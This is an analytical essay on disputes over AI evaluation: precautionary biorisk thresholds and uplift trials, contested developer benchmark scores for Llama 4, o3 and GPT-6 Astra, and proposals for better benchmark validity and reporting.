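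The rule is hard to use because nobody knows p. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. When asked to imagine that a later trial had found a fivefold uplift, they gave a median of 0.7%.

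Suppose such a model would raise the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. If safeguards cost 1 and the loss is 100, that increase is too small to justify them. But if the loss is $1 trillion, the increase adds $4 billion in expected losses, so safeguards that removed it would be worth having at any price below that. These figures are very rough because they include accidental outbreaks, the fivefold uplift is hypothetical, and the middle half of the original forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Two people could accept both the rule and the trial and still disagree about the safeguards.

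### Acting without proof

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and treated it as High as a precaution.

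OpenAI's test results were mixed. The agent scored above the human average on virology questions, but so did GPT-4o, a much older model. On questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures, it scored below the median expert. Outside experts thought it would mostly help people who already had laboratory training, and that its errors could still delay someone with some experience by months. OpenAI mainly argued that its previous models had already been close to the threshold and that several small improvements can together cross it. Fortune (2025) quoted one OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

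Hong and colleagues' participants were still in the laboratory at the time, and the results came out seven months later. Those results are a reason to lower p for models of that generation, but they don't show that OpenAI made a mistake, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that insurance was a waste of money. OpenAI also needed time to build its safeguards, and the METR researcher argues that companies should develop them before a trial shows that they are needed.

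Other companies acted on similar grounds. Anthropic couldn't rule out dangerous uplift from Claude Opus 4 and released it with stronger protections, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

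By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds. According to the outside summary *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In June Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July, and later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections.

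The CB-1 decisions fit the rule well, since Anthropic didn't wait for certainty. The CB-2 finding is harder to assess. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, so even a fairly small chance that the company had misjudged the threshold could be worth acting on. The label "not crossed" contains too little information for a safety decision, because it could apply whether the chance of having crossed CB-2 was 40% or 0.1%.

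A company can also use different precautions for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Using different precautions makes sense if refusals hinder a vaccine researcher more than they hinder most users, and if the company can check who the researcher is.

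### Why absence is harder to show

One success is enough to show that a model can help a beginner, but a failed trial is weaker evidence that it can't, because the participants may have used the model badly or the trial may have been too short or too small. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability because better elicitation might reveal more.

Bayes' rule shows how little a small trial can reassure. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that models double a beginner's odds of success, and otherwise thinks they make no difference. A trial with a 36% chance of detecting the doubling finds nothing significant. It would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time if there were no effect. The updated belief is

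(0.10 × 0.64) / (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

So the null result lowers the probability of uplift only from 10% to 7%. To get it below 1%, the trial would have needed about a 91% chance of detecting the doubling. The probability of harm is lower than the probability of uplift, because someone would also have to want to cause harm and succeed at everything the trial left out.

A trial also measures an average, but misuse may depend on exceptional people. If a model would make one beginner in 100 capable, there is a 46% chance that a group of 77 includes no such person (0.99⁷⁷). However, Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so a real attacker would face obstacles that their participants didn't. The trial could therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk, and the researchers advise against using it as a worst-case estimate.

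A low score on a written test used to be good evidence that a model posed little danger, because a model that knows less than a specialist probably can't replace one. Models now beat experts on most of these tests. Their high scores don't show that they are dangerous, but developers have lost the easiest way to show that the danger is small.

### Two objections

One objection to precautionary classification is that no evidence could overturn it. If no test can prove that an ability is absent, a company could say "we can't rule it out" about every model it makes. OpenAI classified GPT-5 as High in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent three weeks earlier.

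The objection applies to the phrase "can't rule it out", which is true even of a one-in-a-billion chance, but not to the rule, which requires the probability to exceed a threshold. A null result should lower p, as it did for many of Parry and colleagues' forecasters, and enough null results should eventually bring it below C / L. A company can make its precaution testable by saying in advance what result would lead it to relax the safeguards. It should also state the loss it has in mind, since anyone can justify any safeguard by imagining a large enough catastrophe. OpenAI's card doesn't clearly state either the result or the loss.

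The other objection is that developers judge their own thresholds. A company pays most of the cost of its safeguards, while the public would bear most of the loss from an attack, so a company that weighed only its own interests would wait too long to add them. It can also change the threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The old definition covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new standard seems harder to meet, and a month later the company found that Mythos 5 hadn't met it.

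Companies can reply that they know their models best and that outsiders take part. SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent before release, and *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for both the precaution and the external testing. Reporting standards such as STREAM can make the evidence easier to check. But outside testers supply evidence, and the company still decides. Those decisions also depend more and more on judgement, because the best models now get top marks on many of the concrete tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator TheZvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model of that name but thought the process behind it was "breaking down". The objection to companies judging their own models seems mostly correct. It supports letting someone else set the thresholds or verify the findings, but not waiting for proof of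 harm before taking precautions.

### The missing trial

By November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory uplift trial with 2026 models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, compared beginners with and without models, but only on work done at a computer.

Trials take so long that this gap is normal. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in its field tested a model already 21 months old. At that pace, a trial of a model from June 2026 would appear in March 2028. The METR researcher proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, and notes that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known biology benchmark did.

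Repeating the trial would test a disagreement about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues think these models could produce more uplift, while the median forecaster expected only 7% of a model group to complete the core tasks in 2026. If the internet group stayed near 5%, a trial would need roughly 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A trial the size of the first could confirm a large effect, but another null result would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

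The dispute over biological risk is partly a factual one about how much models help beginners. The 2025 trial narrowed that disagreement, but only for the models of its time. People also apply different criteria, because a scientist reporting a discovery and a company deciding on safeguards have different purposes and face different consequences if they are wrong. Precautionary classifications let companies act before anyone had settled the facts, but people still disagree about how much evidence is enough and who should judge it.

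## Developers' announced scores: Llama 4, o3 and GPT-6 Astra

Hong and colleagues published the design of their laboratory trial, so people who disagreed about biological risk could at least agree on what the researchers had done. Outsiders often know much less about the scores a company announces for its own models. In disputes over Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-6 Astra, they couldn't tell exactly which model the company had tested, with what settings, or how many times. That made it hard to distinguish ordinary variation between tests from a company picking its best result.

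### Second place for a different model

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model that scores 20 points higher than another should win about 53% of their contests.

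In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on a leaderboard. Users were confused because they didn't find it better than models ranked below it. This was probably because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the public one, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The released version ranked far lower. Meta admitted that month that it had promoted scores from a version it hadn't given to developers, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

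Meta rejected the wider accusation that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's results. When outsiders couldn't reproduce some of its other scores, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle blamed differences between the cloud services running the model, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models for ...", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

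LeCun was in a good position to know, though he was also leaving to start his own company and had many other complaints about Meta. Al-Dahle's explanation could be partly right. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different cloud services, some services cut answers short or returned errors, which lowered the scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, one model scored around 80% through some services and below 40% through others. Such faults might explain why outsiders got lower scores on ordinary benchmarks, but not the Arena ranking, because Meta had entered a different model there.

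### The best of 27

Meta had also tested many more versions than the public saw. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of two million Arena votes and found 27 private Meta variants on the site in the month before Llama 4's release. Google had ten between January and March. Developers could test several variants, publish the score of the one they preferred and leave the rest unpublished. (Several members of the team worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena and had complained that they appeared too rarely.)

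Picking the variant with the highest score inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each score differs from the variant's true level by chance, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. A single variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47%. On average, the best of 27 equally good variants scores 2.0 standard errors above their true level.

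The equivalent in points depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, and the copies' scores had margins of roughly 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points. LMArena estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that choosing the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, which implies a standard error of about five points.

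| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 11 points | Excess if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues had used a simulation to suggest much bigger gains. They put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, which can't both be right, since testing more variants should raise the best score. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily, and the objection is fair because the spread determines the size of the gain.

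LMArena's answer to the experiment with identical copies is weaker. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference is only noise because the margins of error overlap, but a developer who may choose between two scores benefits from that noise by choosing the higher one.

Fresh votes, cast after the developer has picked its top-scoring model, reduce the excess in the score because they don't reflect the luck that helped that model win. If a score combines 3,000 votes from the selection stage with 3,000 fresh ones, half the excess remains. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Adding 2,000 votes to 3,000 would still leave three-fifths of the excess, or about six or seven of LMArena's 11 points. Most users wouldn't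 notice a difference that small, but it could change which of two close rivals ranks first.

Variants also differ in quality, and LMArena thinks helping developers find their best one is good for everyone. I accept that if the developer then releases that variant, but Meta didn't with Maverick. The chat version it tested was probably much better at winning votes, so new votes would have confirmed its high score instead of correcting it. LMArena says its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the Maverick case.

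In its first reply, LMArena emphasised that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. This disappointed the programmer Willison, who pointed out that a company could still submit dozens of models, publish the best and hide the others' scores. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and allow perhaps three private variants at a time.

Another part of the dispute was over what "open" means. LMArena said Singh and colleagues had put open models' share of the Arena's data at 8.8%, when the correct figure was 40.9%. But the researchers had counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from "open-weight" models (29.7%), which people can download without getting everything used to make them. Together, the two categories made up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

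### From 25% to 10%

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. No earlier model had scored more than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and on 18 April Epoch AI, which makes FrontierMath, reported a score of about 10% for it.

OpenAI told ARC Prize, which had tested a preview of o3 in December, that the released version was a different model. OpenAI described the public version as tuned for speed, Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

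The amount of computing power probably differed too. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive" test-time settings, which use a lot of computing power on each problem. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched what Epoch later measured. So OpenAI hadn't hidden that o3 did worse with less computing power, but people remembered the 25%. More computing power also raised the preview's score on an older puzzle benchmark, from 76% with limited computing to 88% when ARC Prize's testers lifted the limits.

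The problem set had also changed, from 180 problems to 290, but this alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The December system's 25% on the first set means it solved about 45 problems. If all 180 were still in the larger set, it would have scored at least 45/290, or about 16%, even if it had failed every new problem. The rest of the drop must come from the model, the budget or the harness, unless Epoch had removed or corrected many of the old problems.

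Nobody outside OpenAI could say how much each of these contributed. Epoch had the same difficulty with a smaller model, o3-mini. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems with a Python tool, while Epoch got 11% with its own harness. Epoch suggested much the same reasons for the gap as for o3, and added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

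### Who owned the problems

Some people suspected impropriety behind o3's 25% score. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that Epoch's contract barred Epoch from disclosing this until the day o3 was announced. According to Fortune (2025), an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about the funding.

In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. In a reply under the original complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train models on the material. One reader told Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse.

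OpenAI's access to the answers isn't evidence that it trained on them, but it meant that outsiders had to take the company's word that it hadn't. A company can also gain from access without training on the answers, for example by trying several prompts and keeping the one that solves the most problems. Epoch's own result is mildly reassuring about the released model, since a model that had memorised most of the answers should have scored far above 10%. But it is weak evidence about the December version, which outsiders could no longer test.

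The holdout set could have revealed any severe contamination in the December version. A model that solves 25% of such problems on average would get five or fewer of 50 right less than 1% of the time, so a score of 10% on the holdout would have been strong evidence of contamination. But the same model would get ten or fewer (20%) right about a quarter of the time, so the holdout would often fail to detect a modest advantage from having seen the other problems.

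### Astra's moving figures

For GPT-6 Astra, the published scores themselves changed. OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* and found changes on five tests. The table adds the figures from a later copy of the post.

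| Model and test | First copy | After republication | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, hardest FrontierMath tier | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol, hardest FrontierMath tier | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, attacks on recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
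| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, healthcare | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, healthcare | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Several of the first revisions made Astra look better, especially the halved hallucination rate and Fable 5.1's lower score in mathematics. Others helped its rivals or made its improvement over Sol look smaller. OpenAI later reversed most of the changes, raising Fable 5.1's mathematics score to 83% and then higher. The only lasting change in Astra's favour was 0.2 points in coding, while both Claude models kept their higher healthcare scores. I wouldn't expect this pattern from a deliberate plan to flatter Astra, though many people first read the page when it showed the more flattering figures.

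OpenAI told Fortune that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". It also said it had withdrawn the post for a reason unrelated to the scores, but wouldn't disclose that reason.

Noise could explain some of the changes. The mathematics percentages fit a test of 41 problems, so Sol's drop from 83% to 80.5% amounts to one problem and Fable 5.1's to four. But Forlini notes that OpenAI usually copies rivals' scores from published leaderboards. If it did so here, a new run of the test can't explain why Fable 5.1's score moved three times, and someone may have switched sources or made a mistake.

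The hallucination rate is harder to judge because OpenAI didn't publish the number of test items. On a test of 100 items, 4.2% and 2% would mean about four errors and two, a difference that could easily be luck. On a test of 5,000, they would mean 210 errors and 100, which is too large a difference to be luck alone.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers who had earlier interviewed 19 people about how they use benchmarks, made the complaint about the missing item count. They also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get a higher score. A company can do this quickly, they said, and "it's better for their marketing". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the revisions. He said the model version, its settings, the harness and the grading are usually all still changing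 in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revised a score.

These readings are compatible. Last-minute changes give a company several scores to choose from, and it may choose the highest. The launch post openly states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". An embargoed draft gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, its adapter score at maximum effort, and the final post gives 99.9%, its score at high effort.

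A stated rule like this lets readers adjust for the selection of the best score if they know how many effort settings each model had. If six settings were equally good, the best of six runs would score about 1.3 standard errors too high on average, while a rival's single run would not have this upward bias.

OpenAI eventually handled Sol's score on software attacks better. In a footnote to the later copy, it explains that the 5.5% is low because the test stops after 300 turns, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's 39% is seven times the first score and about three and a half times the second. The footnote isn't entirely consistent with what OpenAI had told Fortune, which was that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers couldn't buy.

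### Noise, settings and choice

Epoch AI has measured how much a score can vary without anyone choosing the best one. It ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (a setting for how random the output is), and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch wrote that the differences weren't statistically significant, and that scores varied about as much when it changed nothing. Six points on this test is 12 questions, and a single run has a standard error of about three points. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless presented the range as the effect of the settings.

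Changing the harness has a much clearer effect. Epoch reports that this alone shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. With 500 tasks, gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. So if two companies' scores are eight points apart and readers don't know which harness each used, they have little reason to think one model is better.

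These differences are honest variation, but it is selective reporting when someone picks a result after seeing the scores and doesn't say so. If a company runs GPQA Diamond five times, gets scores around 77% and publishes the best, it will announce about 80.5% on average, even though every score in its records is genuine. An outsider who then gets 77% can't tell whether the company picked its best score or ran the test once and got lucky.

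Over many models, luck should push announced scores both up and down, while selection should only push them up. Epoch AI compared eight companies' GPQA Diamond scores with its own and found no significant difference for any of them. That includes Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch measured 67%. Seven of the companies had reported their own score. Six of those scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. That could well be chance, and it suggests that any general inflation on this benchmark is small. It's weaker evidence about tests that need a harness, where a company has many more settings to choose from.

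The comparison doesn't rule out LeCun's charge against Meta either. Epoch's figure has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the comparison probably wouldn't detect a variant that scored three points higher than the released one.

Different disclosures would have helped in each dispute. For Llama 4, outsiders needed the exact model version that produced each score and the scores of all the variants Meta had tested. For o3, they needed the computing budget, the harness and a list of the problems the model had solved, so that Epoch could compare results on the same problems. For Astra, they needed the number of test items and runs and a dated explanation of each revision, which would have answered most of Reuel and Hardy's questions. Epoch already publishes some of this for its own tests, including the prompt, response and score for every question.

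The number of unpublished runs is the hardest of these to verify. LMArena records every variant a developer enters and could publish that record. When a company tests a model on its own computers, nobody else knows how many attempts it made, so a full log of the best run proves that the run happened but not that it was typical. To show that it didn't just pick its best result, the company would have to commit in advance to which run will count or let an outsider do the testing.

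These disputes were mainly about facts that only the companies knew. Meta admitted which Llama 4 model had ranked second, and Epoch's test showed roughly what the released o3 could do under Epoch's conditions, but outsiders still can't fully explain o3's drop or Astra's revisions. People also disagree about whether the purpose of an announced score is to show the best a company can achieve or what customers will get. More disclosure would make this disagreement clearer but wouldn't resolve it.

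## Which changes to test design and reporting settle disputes

Meta and OpenAI could have answered many of the questions about Llama 4 and o3 by publishing their settings. Besides such disclosure, researchers have proposed that evaluators define an ability before testing it, let outsiders run the tests, or agree with their critics beforehand on what a result would mean. Each reform can end some disagreements but not others, and there is little evidence so far about how widely people have adopted them.

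### Defining the ability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. The team used keywords and an AI model to narrow down 46,114 conference papers, and 29 experts read the rest. They found a lack of statistical testing. Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did.

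These counts are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement scored 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that score would mean the reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. Benchmark makers should define the ability being tested, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose items that represent the whole task, and explain the weaknesses of any dataset they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, study the models' errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. The AIME mathematics exam shows why the weaknesses of reused data matter. It bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep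 the arithmetic simple, and a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Most of the benchmarks already defined what they were testing, so requiring a definition won't end many arguments by itself. A definition can still turn part of an argument into a factual question, though it won't persuade a critic who thinks the definition is wrong. For example, if a benchmark's definition of reasoning excludes repeating memorised answers, a critic who suspects memorisation can test for it, and both sides know what a positive result would mean.

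### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start with the claim someone wants to make about a model. Suppose a model does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. One person claims that it can also solve the linear algebra questions in a textbook, and another that it reasons about mathematics as well as human experts do. Anyone can check the first claim by giving the model those questions. The second needs much more support because it is about an abstract ability that nobody can measure directly.

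The framework has five kinds of validity. Evaluators should ask whether the test covers the relevant material, whether its scores agree with an accepted measure or predict a later outcome, and whether it measures only the intended ability. They should also ask whether the result holds in other settings and what happens when people act on it. Which questions matter most depends on the claim. The textbook claim depends mainly on whether olympiad scores predict textbook scores, which they may do even if nobody agrees on what the olympiad measures. For the claim about reasoning, olympiad scores should rise and fall with scores on other reasoning tests, and should not simply follow memory or verbal fluency.

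Some researchers have begun to use the framework. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies it to evidence that AI systems might escape human control, but drops two of the five kinds of validity. It drops one of them, agreement with an accepted measure, because no accepted measures exist for the abilities in question. This is a serious gap, since people who distrust a new test can't compare it with one they already trust. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation, so the framework probably hasn't changed common practice much.

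### The same answers under different theories

According to Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already has a theory of what capability is, and should state it. The usual theory is that capability is the average share of correct answers, which makes every question equally informative. Item response theory, which many standardised exams use, gives more credit for harder questions. In its simplest form, the chance p of a correct answer depends on the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

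p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

If a model gets 70% of the questions right, its ability is 0.85 above their difficulty. A score of 70% therefore implies an ability of 1.85 if the questions have difficulty 1, but only 0.85 if they have difficulty 0.

Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks with reworded questions, then analysed the results under four theories. One model was equally accurate on two tasks but showed more ability on the harder one. Two of the theories treat capability as a set of skills that the researchers specify. In one analysis, poor performance at recommending films could only lower the estimate of a model's social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson added world knowledge to the list of skills, they could attribute the poor performance to a lack of knowledge instead, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly even though the models' answers were the same.

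The two researchers propose an Evaluation Card with four parts. Evaluators would say what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured (for example, by skill), which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether their conclusions hold under a different theory. Filling in the card won't establish which list of skills is correct, but it might help two people see that they disagree about whether a model lacks social reasoning or knowledge of films. They could then test the model's knowledge of films separately.

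### A claim rewritten

Suppose a developer announces that its model "has graduate-level reasoning" because it answered 154 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. The example isn't far-fetched, since Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce a developer's chart that presents GPQA scores in much this way. A version of the claim that meets these demands might read:

> The version of Model M released on 1 March answered 154 of 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly (78%, 95% interval 72% to 84%), with one attempt per question and no tools. This score measures its average accuracy on specialist multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which require both knowledge and reasoning. We expect similar accuracy on new questions of the same kind, and a score below 70% on 198 of them would be evidence against that. We have not tested reworded questions or written answers.

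The 70% limit allows for luck in both sets of questions. Someone who suspects contamination can now check by writing new questions, and someone who wants to use the model for open-ended scientific work can see that the developer hasn't tested it for that.

The developer had to stop calling what it measured "reasoning". To justify using the word again, the developer could show that the model still does well when the questions supply all the facts, and that its GPQA scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of reasoning. That would satisfy some critics, but not those who think reasoning has to work the way it does in people.

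### What published evaluations leave out

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. Some criteria cover design, such as whether the makers define the tested ability and explain how to interpret the score. Others cover upkeep, such as whether the code still works and whether users can report problems. A benchmark earns 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion, and the researchers consider an average of 10 reasonably good. MMLU came last with 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Developers had reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

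Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks came without repeated runs or any measure of uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results, and four more had a script for only some of those results. When outsiders get a different score on such a benchmark, they have to work out whether the difference is real or comes from a mistake in rebuilding the test.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for how companies report benchmarks of chemical and biological danger when they publish new models. Its 28 criteria include reporting the number of questions, the exact model version, the number of runs and how well people did. Companies should also report what results would have changed their conclusion and whether there were notable disagreements over how to interpret the results.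 If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of those, which suggests that the companies could improve their reports by copying one another. Individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

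None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what would have changed the company's conclusion. Without that statement, outsiders can't check a company's finding that it "can't rule out" a danger.

Some missing details are easy to add. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it was better than those models but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

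All three model reports came out before STREAM, so the study provides a baseline rather than evidence that the standard has changed anything. The three assessors had also helped write the standard, though they gave the companies a chance to object to their ratings.

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues wrote that no widely used standard existed for documenting tests of dangerous capabilities. But *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project from Jo and Wilson's card, collected 730 recommended practices from 52 studies. Some of the studies used "evaluation" to mean a narrow performance test and others an assessment of risks to society, so their recommendations differed. The paper sorts the recommendations into a five-part framework but doesn't cover tests of agents. It also cites a recent reminder from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, that people should rarely treat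 AI evaluation as a solved problem. Meanwhile, the EU's AI Act already lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk.

### Publishing several results

Reed and colleagues' study also shows how a single test condition can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when asked to pick one correct answer to each question. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

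The first pair of scores may be flat because the easier version was saturated, but a reader who saw only that pair would think that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology. Publishing both pairs, as ARC Prize did with Astra's two harnesses, prevents two people from arguing about progress when each has seen a different test. It doesn't show which version better indicates danger. Someone might prefer the harder version because it separates the models, while someone else might prefer the easier one, thinking that a beginner in a laboratory usually needs only one good suggestion.

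If all the results favor the same model, though, people don't need to agree on a criterion. When one model beats another with and without tools, on one attempt and on ten, anyone who accepts one of those conditions can agree that it's better. In Jo and Wilson's experiment, average accuracy and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order, so a reader who wanted only the ranking could use either.

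### Secret questions and outside testers

Publishing a benchmark's questions risks contamination, but keeping them secret makes the benchmark harder to check. Reviewers found SWE-bench's faulty tests by reading them, which outsiders couldn't have done with a secret benchmark. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included results from 33 private questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether these tested factual recall or planning. They suggest publishing one example question, with the dangerous details removed, because a single question adds little risk of contamination.

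Outside testers also have trouble keeping questions secret when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because they have to send the questions there. If the developer keeps a copy, the questions are no longer secret from the company that would gain most from having them. In June 2026, ARC Prize decided not to test Claude Fable 5 under Anthropic's data-retention terms. That protected its semi-private games but left people without the independent score they wanted. This conflict can arise even if nobody plans to cheat, because a developer can have good reasons to keep what users send, such as investigating misuse.

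Testers can avoid it by generating new questions for every run, as Apple's researchers could with their puzzles. This works well when a program can write the questions and check the answers, which is much harder in virology. Reuel and colleagues point out that changing the questions also makes scores less comparable from year to year.

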